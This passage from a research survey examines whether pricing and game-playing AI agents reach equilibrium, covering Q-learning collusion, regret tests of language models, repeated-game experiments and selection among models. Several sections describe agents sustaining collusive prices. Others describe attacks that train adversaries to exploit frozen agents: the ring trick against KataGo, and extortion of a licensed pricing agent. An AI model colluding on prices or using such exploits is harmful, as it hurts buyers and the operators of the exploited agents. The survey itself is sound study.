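The return to high prices has a simpler explanation. Two frozen tables determine the next pair of prices from the current pair, and there are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. For 914 of the trained pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices returned there after any disturbance. Even with tables of random numbers, prices returned to their earlier level in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The tables may also explain why a small forced cut led to further cuts. A table's responses to nearby prices need not be similar, so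 a small disturbance can trigger a large response.

Another test used an opponent that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Seventy-seven percent of the trained programs undercut it within four periods. The researchers wrote two punishment strategies by hand, which showed that the tables were large enough to hold one, but training hadn't produced any.

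The likely cause is that random trials become rare during training. The programs then visit only a few situations, so most entries in the table rest on little or no experience. Neither program tries the plan that would exploit its partner, so neither learns that the plan would work. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium.

These results concern lookup tables, which learn about each situation separately. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so it might respond more sensibly to an unfamiliar rival. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports on pairs of neural-network agents trained to set prices, each free to choose any price within a range. The agents could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, and one-period deviations were unprofitable in 36% of tests. Where punishment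 didn't support the high prices, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These are encouraging signs of equilibrium, but a one-period test would miss longer plans like the ink shop's.

### Collusion that survives a new partner

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learners with 20 possible prices and several levels of production cost. When the programs could see both firms' last prices, collusion disappeared between frozen programs that had the same costs but had not trained together, and profits fell on average to the one-period equilibrium level. When their costs also differed, the profit measure was 72% lower than between training partners. They also found a way to make high prices survive rematching.

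In a later experiment, each program saw only its own last price. Training still produced high profits at some cost levels, especially the higher ones, and frozen programs paired with strangers now did almost as well as those paired with their training partners. The programs could no longer learn responses tailored to one partner, so changing partners reduced their profits less.

But this kind of collusion can't be an equilibrium. A rival that never sees a firm's price can't react to a cut, so the firm should choose the most profitable price for the current period. If both firms did this, they would be at an equilibrium of the one-period game. Prices stay high only because neither program undercuts the other. Consistent with this, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs earned less after rematching if they kept learning than if they were frozen.

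They conclude that firms might collude by coordinating how they design their programs, even if each firm trains its own. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) similarly found that agents had difficulty all earning high profits when their training settings differed. It reports that an agent that also learns to model its rivals can overcome this problem.

Luo and colleagues treated the choice of agent itself as a game in which each firm chooses a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate for updating it in the market. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how much each earned with its training partner and against an opponent playing a best response. They then simulated 10,000 periods of play between ten combinations of policy type and learning rate.

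When the firms had equal costs, there was one equilibrium in which both chose policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and updated them quickly. Their profits were then about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, the firms chose at random among three combinations of policy and updating speed, and profits were about 50% of the way. When one firm had lower costs, it preferred a competitive policy with very slow updating, and collusion largely disappeared.

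This shows that collusion between strangers can result from sensible choices by the firms, at least among the ten options. It doesn't show that frozen policies stay in equilibrium, because each firm chose a program that kept learning in the market.

Luo and colleagues also tested language-model agents, whose weights were frozen but whose prompts included a record of earlier play. With four possible prices and 50 rounds, they found two equilibria among six combinations of prompt and record, both with profits close to full collusion. But a language model doesn't always restore coordination. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired one with a trained Q-learner. Sustained collusion did not emerge in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds with the Q-learner frozen, or in ten more with it still learning.

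Luo and colleagues found that programs that had trained together could earn profits more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level with little or no adaptation. If both ink shops license agents that one vendor trained as a pair, the shops may therefore keep a convention that agents from separate vendors would lose.

### Networks from separate training runs

Deep networks can also become too specialised to their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced the population method PSRO, called this joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of networks in separate runs that differed only in their random seeds, then compared each network's score with its training partner to its scores with networks from other runs. If D is the average score with training partners and O the average with strangers, the proportional loss is

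(D − O) / D.

Eschenbaum and colleagues used the same formula for their 72% figure. Lanctot and colleagues found losses of 34%, 63% and 72% in three versions of a two-player laser tag game, and under 1% in a game about gathering apples. Training against a mixture of policies reduced the laser tag losses to between 5% and 15%.

The problem therefore extends beyond lookup tables, but its size depends heavily on the game. A low score with agents from other training runs doesn't by itself show that the original pair was out of equilibrium, since separate runs may have reached different equilibria, as in Chicken.

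### What low exploitability guarantees

Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem, even if training stops slightly short of equilibrium. Let u be player 1's payoff and v its value at equilibrium. Suppose training produces the strategies x and y. The players' combined gain from switching to best responses is

ε = max over a of u(a, y) − min over b of u(x, b).

The first term is at least v, so x earns at least v − ε against every opponent, including ones nobody has trained yet. Likewise, y concedes at most v + ε.

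If a second training run has a combined gain of ε′, then player 1 from the first run and player 2 from the second can each gain at most ε + ε′ by switching strategies. So it is enough to test each run separately, as long as the test covers every possible opponent strategy.

In general-sum games, the same calculation doesn't work because one player's gain isn't the other's loss. A combined gain of zero shows only that x and y are best responses to each other, not how either would do against a new opponent.

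The guarantee in zero-sum games also depends on measuring exploitability, which a record of wins doesn't do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by self-play and was already stronger than any human, while KataGo's weights were frozen. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

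The attacker's most successful method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo often rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Self-play had made KataGo's policy excellent in common positions but left a serious weakness in rare ones. Because KataGo's weights were frozen, the attacker could train against a fixed opponent.

The weakness was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Since Go is a two-player zero-sum game, a policy close to equilibrium would have resisted them all.

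### Finding equilibria from fixed records

A vendor may have records of past play but no simulator. The agent then can't try new strategies against an opponent that adapts, so it is even harder to know how the agent would do against a new opponent.

*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the players in the records chose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. An agent that imitates them usually loses to an opponent that always plays paper. An agent that learns the best response to the records always plays paper, so it loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors. Neither agent finds the equilibrium, even though the records contain every combination of actions.

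A policy learned from recorded games is easier to exploit when the records lack some combinations of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, Chen and colleagues give one player a second version of rock with the same payoffs, but the records contain it only in rounds where it beat scissors. A learner that trusted those records would always choose it, and an opponent could win every round by playing paper. Their method reweights the recorded games to simulate different opponents and steers the learner away from actions with little evidence behind them.

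Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a general-sum bargaining game using records of past play. Two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten turns. The records rarely cover every way a player could depart from a proposed solution, so they generally can't be used to verify that the solution is an equilibrium. Nguyen and Wellman therefore looked for strategies that a player would probably gain little by switching away from.

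The method trains several neural networks to predict what will happen in the game. Their predictions should agree where the records are informative, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. The method then runs a version of PSRO on the predicted game, penalising strategies that lead to uncertain situations and favouring those whose possible counter-moves are well covered by the records.

With 2,000 recorded games from a mixture of equilibrium policies, the average gain from switching strategies in the real game was 0.64 points. It was 1.40 with 2,000 games of random play and 3.98 with 500. A moderate penalty worked best. Stronger penalties made the predicted payoffs more accurate but kept the method from finding good strategies.

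Imitating good players moved the solution further from equilibrium. A simpler method without the uncertainty penalties, using the same 2,000 games from equilibrium policies, had an average gain from switching of 0.73. Mixing its solution with a policy that imitated those games raised the gain to 1.68. Nguyen and Wellman point out that a mixture of equilibria in a general-sum game need not be an equilibrium, so an agent that copies only expert play can still end up with a poor strategy.

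Calculating these gains required training new opponents in the real game. A vendor with only records could not do this before deployment, so it would learn how exploitable its agent was only when a rival took advantage of it.

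## How far language models adapt within an interaction

If an ink shop's agent can learn from the prices in its context, the shop doesn't have to wait for the vendor to retrain it when a new rival starts to exploit it. The classical theorems could then apply after deployment, but only if the agent adapts well enough to meet their conditions. Some researchers have tested this by measuring regret, and others by checking whether agents move towards a best response or an equilibrium as a game goes on.

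### The regret of GPT-4

In 2024, Park and colleagues measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. In most tests, the prompt listed the loss from every action in every earlier round, and the model gave a probability for each action. The prompt included an instruction to use this history but didn't explain how or mention regret.

No finite experiment can show that average regret goes to zero, so the study used two statistical tests. One checked whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds. The other fitted a curve in which total regret grows as t^b, where t is the number of rounds, and checked whether b was below 1. These tests are lenient, since an agent whose total regret is t + 1 would pass both even though its average regret never falls below 1.

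The models passed in most cases. The table gives the fitted exponent b for GPT-4o and two standard no-regret rules over 500 rounds. The researchers gave GPT-4o only each action's total loss so far, to keep the prompts short. The first rule is a form of multiplicative weights. The second, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest sum.

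| How costs were generated | GPT-4o | Multiplicative weights | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Regular waves | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's exponents are all below 1, though the one for the steady trend wasn't statistically significant. An exponent of 0.85 means very slow learning, since halving the average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about 6 times at 0.60. Relative to the standard rules, the models did better in shorter runs, where they saw the full history.

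Park and colleagues then had the models play one another in six types of two-player game and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models didn't see the payoff tables, but after each round they learned what each of their actions would have earned. Their regret was often lower than that of the standard rules, and it again grew more slowly than the number of rounds. If that slow growth continued indefinitely for every player, the record of play would approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

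### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 did well when losses followed an exact pattern. When the action with the lower loss alternated every round, GPT-4 detected the pattern and switched with it, which beat any fixed action. But Park and colleagues found two simple cases in which they couldn't rule out regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds, for either GPT-4 or the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

The first was a noisy version of the alternating pattern. In each round, one action had a loss between 9 and 10, and the other had a loss of 25/t, capped at 10. Choosing each action with equal probability would have left almost no regret, because each had the lower loss half the time.

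The second used an opponent that saw the model's probabilities before setting the losses. It assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured and 0 to the other. If the model gives the favoured action a probability of 0.7 in every round, it loses 7 a round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 a round, so at least one of them averages 5 or less, and the model's regret is at least 2 a round. Multiplicative weights avoids this by keeping the two probabilities close to even. The language models that Foster later tested also had trouble mixing their choices.

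How well GPT-4 adapted also depended on the form of the record. In one test, losses alternated for a while and then one action's loss became permanently high. GPT-4 did better than every fixed action when it saw the full history, but much worse than the standard rules when it saw only each action's total loss. Multiplicative weights needs only those totals, but they leave out the pattern that GPT-4 was using. An agent that keeps only running totals in its memory file could therefore adapt worse than the same agent with a full record.

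*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (2025) varies the record of past play given to the agents. It compares histories that list only an agent's own actions with histories that include everyone's, and feedback on payoffs with feedback on regret. Regret measured this way depends on both the model and how the history is recorded, so a vendor can't assume that a result for one prompt will hold for another.

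### How human data could teach a no-regret rule

Park and colleagues also suggested how pretraining on human text could produce low regret. Suppose a training text contains t noisy reports of each action's loss, followed by the action that is truly best. For example, a movie service might record what a user clicked, and a survey might then record the user's favourite movie.

Let L(a) be the sum of the reported costs of action a, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each report. If the noise is Gaussian and little is known beforehand, the true cost of a is distributed around L(a)/t with a standard deviation of σ/√t. A model that predicts such texts perfectly names each action as often as that action would turn out to be the best. This is the same as drawing a possible true cost for every action and choosing the lowest. Multiplying all the costs by t doesn't change which is lowest,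 so the model in effect chooses the action with the lowest value of

L(a) + σ√t N(a),

where N(a) is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, which has low regret even when an opponent chooses the costs.

When σ is 1 and action A's reported total is 10 lower than B's after 100 reports, the model names A 76% of the time. If the gap grows to 40 after 400 reports, it names A 92% of the time.

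If language models copy people, the theorem could explain how they learn during play. They would inherit a way of responding to evidence instead of a fixed habit. But the argument requires texts that end with the right action, and much of what people write about their decisions records mistakes. Park and colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to GPT-4's choices. The rule predicted those choices well where regret had grown slowly, but poorly in the two cases where GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 could apparently behave like a no-regret learner, but not reliably.

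### Prediction and training for low regret

Later work has examined what a model would need to have low regret against any opponent. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, studied an agent that predicts its opponent's next action and then responds to the prediction. If the opponent's actions come from the distribution the model learned, always choosing the best response gives an expected regret of zero or less. But because the agent's choices are deterministic, an opponent who knows the model can make its regret high in at least one game.

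Adding noise to the response solves this problem for some predictors. One such predictor counts how often the opponent has used each action, adds one to every count, and gives each action a probability proportional to the result. An agent that responds to those predictions with a suitable amount of noise behaves much like multiplicative weights.

Mohri and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small change to any predictor's distribution over opponents' actions can give it low regret, provided that it has access to the whole history. The predictor assigned very low probability to histories in which acting on its predictions has done much worse than a fixed action, so changing its predictions after such histories barely reduces its accuracy.

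This can fail when the model sees only a limited window of past actions. For some patterns of opponent play, no low-regret predictor with the same window comes close to the original, even if the window covers a constant fraction of the game. With a longer window, average regret shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of extra actions covered. Ignoring constants, 100 extra days of prices would bring an ink agent's average regret down to about a tenth of the payoff scale.

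A developer can also train a model directly for low regret. Park and colleagues proposed a training objective that measures the model's regret on many generated sequences of losses and gives the most weight to the sequences where its regret is highest. No one has to label the right action. For a very simple network with one attention layer, they proved that the network that minimizes this objective follows a known no-regret rule. Small networks trained this way did about as well as the standard rules in both of the cases where GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 had lower regret than these networks in repeated games.

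*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to mixed strategies and to swap regret, the kind that must vanish for play to approach correlated equilibrium. A frozen network can therefore implement a learning rule that the classical theorems cover. These results concern small networks built for the purpose, so they don't show that a general-purpose language model implements such a rule.

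### Kang's repeated games

Kang accompanied the theorem on Bayesian learning with experiments on a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B. Two copies of the model played each other in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game between shops that can take turns to run promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 75% after every round. The agents followed one of three procedures:

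- **Direct choice.** The model chose an action immediately, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- **Prediction first.** The model predicted the opponent's next action, and a second prompt asked which action was best in this round.
- **Planning.** The model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. A separate program then simulated the agent's own possible strategies against it and played the one that earned the most.

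Kang scored play in rounds 190 to 200 and averaged the scores over 20 runs per game. A lenient score counted any action pair that belonged to an equilibrium of the single-round game or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. A strict score counted only pairs that belonged to the cooperative equilibrium. In some runs, the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations. The table gives the range across the five games.

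| Score | Direct choice | Prediction first | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Lenient, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Strict, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The lenient scores are weak evidence of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always defected without reading the history would score 100%. When payoffs were known, direct choice also scored 100% in four of the five games and failed only in the one with the buyer and seller.

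The model was the same throughout, so the rise in strict scores from 0% to nearly 100% came from adding the planner. The model only had to name the opponent's strategy, and it was prompted to "strongly expect" the cooperative one. A program that ignored the history and always returned the suggested name would have given the planner the same information. When payoffs were unknown, the code also estimated them with a formula.

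Kang interprets the strict scores as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs, and the results support that reading. But if two ink shops used agents from different vendors, no experimenter would give both agents the same list of strategies and tell each what to expect.

The other two procedures also put the model at a disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best action in a single round is to defect, so asking the model for the best action in this round discouraged cooperation. Kang didn't test the model with its ordinary reasoning on and no planner, a setup closer to how a shop would use it.

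### Contributions that do not fall

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested whether models adapt without a planner. The study used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. Teo ran these models with five randomness settings, two levels of numerical precision and three wordings of the game, for a total of 360 combinations.

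In each of the main game's ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing a token costs its owner 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes.

People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the human data that Teo used, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. They fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

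By the standard of regret, these models didn't learn. Each token a player contributes adds 0.6 to their regret, whatever the others do, so a player who keeps contributing 10 tokens adds 6 every round. Multiplicative weights would push contributions towards zero. But as in the ink market, the players would earn less if they all learned this way, because each earns 32 a round if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

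Flat contributions are weaker evidence that the models ignored one another. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others contributed on average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more tokens for each extra token the others gave, much like people who cooperate conditionally. Each group had four copies of the same model with the same settings, so if each copy matched what the others gave, contributions would stay flat even though every player was responding to the history. Human groups mix people who cooperate with people who don't, so cooperative members have more reason to change what they give.

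The models also did not defect in the last round. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so it responded to the type of game. But when the prompt stated which round was the last, the model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a contribution level that suits the type of game and keep to it, instead of working through the particular game.

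That conclusion may not apply to current models. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter version is small compared with leading commercial systems. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did defect in the last round of games with a fixed end. Defecting in the last round requires planning ahead rather than learning from the opponent's moves, so the benchmark doesn't show whether larger models adapt to their opponents.

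### Networks that learn to best respond

The networks that Weis and colleagues trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma adapted much more clearly. They were small recurrent networks, which process a history one step at a time, not language models. In the main experiment, each network played half its training games against another learning network and half against random fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

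Networks trained only against the fixed strategies learned to approach a best response within a single game. Networks trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which mattered. Networks ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners, or if they trained on the full mixture but were told at the start of each game which opponent they faced.

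Both changes removed the need to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves, so training did less to develop the responsiveness that lets one player influence another during a game. Training against varied opponents therefore led the networks to learn during play, which changed the outcome of training.

### Extorting a frozen learner

The ability to adapt also creates a weakness. Weis and colleagues took a network that had learned to best respond within a game, froze its weights, and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best option while keeping most of the benefit for itself.

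Their game has the same payoffs as the ink market on a different scale, so we can use the shops to illustrate extortion. Suppose shop 1's agent always posts a low price after shop 2 has posted low, and posts high with probability 5/7 after shop 2 has posted high. For shop 2, posting high costs 4 today but raises the chance that shop 1 posts high tomorrow from zero to 5/7, which is worth 8 × 5/7, or about 5.7. A patient shop 2 should therefore always post high, which earns it about 7.7 a day and shop 1 about 11.1.

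Shop 2 accepts this because it earns 7.7, more than the 6 it would earn if both posted low. In the experiments, the extorting network earned the equivalent of about 9.6 a day with one training method and 11 with another, compared with the 10 each shop would earn if they cooperated equally.

The result depends on the frozen network adapting to its opponent's moves during each game, while the opponent's weights change between games in response to how the frozen network adapts. The frozen network can learn which strategy it is facing, but not that its opponent has been trained to exploit the way it learns. A competitor could exploit a commercial pricing agent in the same way by licensing it and training a new agent against it in simulation.

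Low regret would prevent this kind of extortion, but the agent would earn less. An agent that used multiplicative weights would soon post low almost every time, so shop 1 couldn't extort it, but both shops would earn about 6. The extorted agent earns more than that, even though its regret grows by 4 every day. In a repeated game, a test of regret and a test of best response can therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

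Weis and colleagues took two networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each network pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. With one training method this led to cooperation, but with the other some pairs later went back to defecting. Two vendors' agents might follow the same path if both vendors kept retraining them, but an agent with frozen weights could not.

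A vendor can limit the damage by choosing a less accommodating rule before freezing the agent. If shop 2's agent copied shop 1's last price, a patient rival that trained against it would do best by always posting high, and both shops would earn 10 a day. Against a rival that always posted high, the copying agent would earn less than a best responder because it would never undercut. But if each faced a rival trained to exploit it, the copying agent would earn 10 a day and the best responder 7.7.

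## Whether model releases and markets behave like an evolutionary process

If a rival learns to exploit a shop's agent, the shop can license a different one. If many shops do this and the more profitable agents spread, the mix of agents in use could approach equilibrium. This can happen only if selection outweighs chance, finishes before the market changes, and favors agents for their profit in the game itself.

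### Selection on prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim and colleagues showed that market pressure alone can change how a population of frozen models behaves. Their market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

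In one version of the market, each wrong answer cost 500. In another, mistakes were free but every token of output cost 1. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording one from the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without money, two random agents left each round and their replacements descended from random survivors. The researchers ran each version ten times.

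| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

The agents couldn't adapt because they had no memory, feedback or information about how the market paid them. Selection was still quick. With fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three early mistakes in a row were enough to bankrupt it. Accuracy reached 94% after about 19 replacements per run, fewer than the number of agents in the market.

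Selection may not explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral version, about half as much as with fines. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but Claude may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. With token charges, the process hadn't finished after 25 rounds, since the average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100.

Accuracy fell sharply under token charges because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Shops that select for cheap, short answers could also unintentionally change agents' strategic play. In Foster's experiment, for example, Nemotron favoured Top much more strongly when it reasoned first than when it answered immediately.

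However, each agent's income in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment depended only on its own answers, so the best prompt was the same whatever prompts the other agents used. The experiment shows that selection can act quickly on frozen models. Because the agents were not playing a game against one another, it can't tell us whether selection leads to equilibrium.

### Populations that play one another

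An older experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), did make agents' payoffs depend on one another. It gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource and paired them at random. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

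Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. The GPT-4o agents grew less trusting over the generations. Newer models have since replaced all three. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the initial strategies. Every run used the same selection rule, so the rule alone didn't determine the outcome.

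High scores also don't show that a group had reached a lasting equilibrium. Giving nothing always earns the most in the current round, but agents can sustain giving by helping only those with good records. Vallinder and Hughes cite a result that this rule resists free riders if the benefit of a gift, multiplied by the probability of knowing the recipient's record, exceeds the gift's cost. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so donors must know the record more than half the time. But agents that give to everyone earn just as much in such a group, so they can spread by chance, as Mice can among Retaliators, and free riders can then return.

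*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that agree better with theory. Defection thrived when each match had a 25% chance of continuing after every round, while a stable mix of strategies emerged in one tournament where the chance was 75%. With the game's standard payoffs, as in the repeated ink game, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the next round counts for at least half as much as the current one, which here means the match must have at least a 50% chance of continuing.

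*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a larger population of 512 users. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each model had already written strategies for both attitudes as computer programs, which played the games. Users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more.

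In one of the three games, every contribution is doubled and the total is divided equally among the group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. With larger groups, the simulated populations ended up with mostly selfish agents and low total payoffs, in line with the equilibrium of a single round.

Another game shows that selection can lead to a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium, but so is exactly half the group contributing, since any contributor who stopped would save 1 but lose 2. The simulations also compared only six combinations of model and attitude, so a strategy outside that list might earn more.

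Other studies calculate where selection would lead instead of simulating users. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how three personas did against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and put the payoffs into the replicator equation. Without communication, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86% of draws. When agents could communicate, the most common end point was a population of benevolent agents, at 70%. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the same equation to three types of Kimi-K2 agent. These calculations assume that users copy whatever earns the most, the assumption that most needs testing in real markets.

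In small populations, chance can also produce what looks like convergence. *Not a Monolith* (2026) simulates selection among strategies from four Chinese laboratories in populations of 12, using a Moran process. Each step copies one member, chosen with probability proportional to its success, and removes another at random. Even if all strategies earned the same, one type would take over such a population within about 130 steps on average. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the winning type plays an equilibrium.

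### What selection rewards

Like the predatory ink shop, a model can spread by doing better than its immediate rivals, even if it earns little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which groups of deployed models must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Selection within a single group favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, and groups selected in this way met their target less often than groups chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk was moderate or high. The winner could change if selection was weak or the researchers removed one of the candidates.

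Buyers may also judge models by something other than payoffs in the game. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* simulates models that spread according to their test scores, which only partly reflect their real value. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed the models' average real value. That average did rise when scores tracked value more closely, from about zero with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. If shops chose agents by general test scores, faster switching would therefore do little to improve pricing.

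Adoption data suggest that pricing skill has little influence on which models spread. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The most downloaded one detects explicit images, and the one with the most direct descendants, FLUX.1-dev, generates images. The data don't cover the commercial models that most shops would license, but they show that people adopt models for varied reasons.

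Two comparisons suggest that current models do not play as if selection for payoffs had already shaped them for the games tested. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game about racing to develop AI, in which an evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the private risk is low and 2% when it is high. A Qwen model always played safe when the game was described as being about technology, but up to about 33% of its choices were unsafe under other descriptions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five models, taken together, cooperated more as the stakes rose, while an evolutionary baseline defected more. Both papers caution that the evolutionary predictions concern populations under selection, whereas the models were fixed, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory.

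### What new models inherit

Copies of a model stay identical only while its developer leaves it unchanged. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.6 will use the same underlying model for its lifetime.

Inheritance between different models is looser. Laufer and colleagues traced family trees on Hugging Face from base models to fine-tuned versions, including one IBM model with 146 derivatives across five generations. The researchers compared the models' metadata, such as languages, tasks and licences, and the documents describing them. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike on average than a parent and its child.

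Random copying errors would make a child model resemble its parent more than its siblings, because it is one step from its parent and two steps from each sibling. The observed pattern is the opposite, which suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. For example, derivatives moved from supporting many languages towards English only, and from restrictive licences towards permissive ones.

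This is evidence of both inheritance and a response to outside pressures, but it concerns labels and documents, not behaviour in games. An economist would need to test parent and child models in the same games to know whether a successful policy survives fine-tuning.

### How many generations convergence would need

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, with versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in between. That is four replacements in 20 months, or one every five months. OpenAI took eight years to get from the first GPT to GPT-6, though it released many intermediate versions. At Anthropic's pace, the ten generations in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment would take almost four years.

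Selection among models already on sale can be faster, because shops can switch whenever they like. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, each user compares results with one random user per generation and copies that user's choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one option always earned 0.1 more than the rest, users would copy it 52.5% of the time they met it, but its own users would also abandon it 47.5% of the time they met someone else. It would take about 92 generations to grow from 1% of users to half. That is nearly eight years if users compare results monthly, and 38 years if they do so only at each new release. Willis and colleagues themselves say that their model identifies where selection leads, not how long it takes.

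Users who respond more strongly to profits would converge faster, but they first have to notice the difference in profits. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested how many repetitions researchers need to distinguish models in five games. The share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off at about 150 repetitions. If a shop needed 150 days of sales to compare models, Anthropic would typically have released a new version before the shop finished. A vendor with thousands of customers could collect the same number of observations in one day.

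Such a vendor could also retrain its agent on data from live use, as operators of recommendation systems often do. Suppose it adjusts the probability of posting a high ink price every night, by a gradient step of size 0.01 on one-day profit. The gradient is always −4, so the probability falls by 0.04 a night. An agent that started by always posting the high price would always post the low one after 25 nights.

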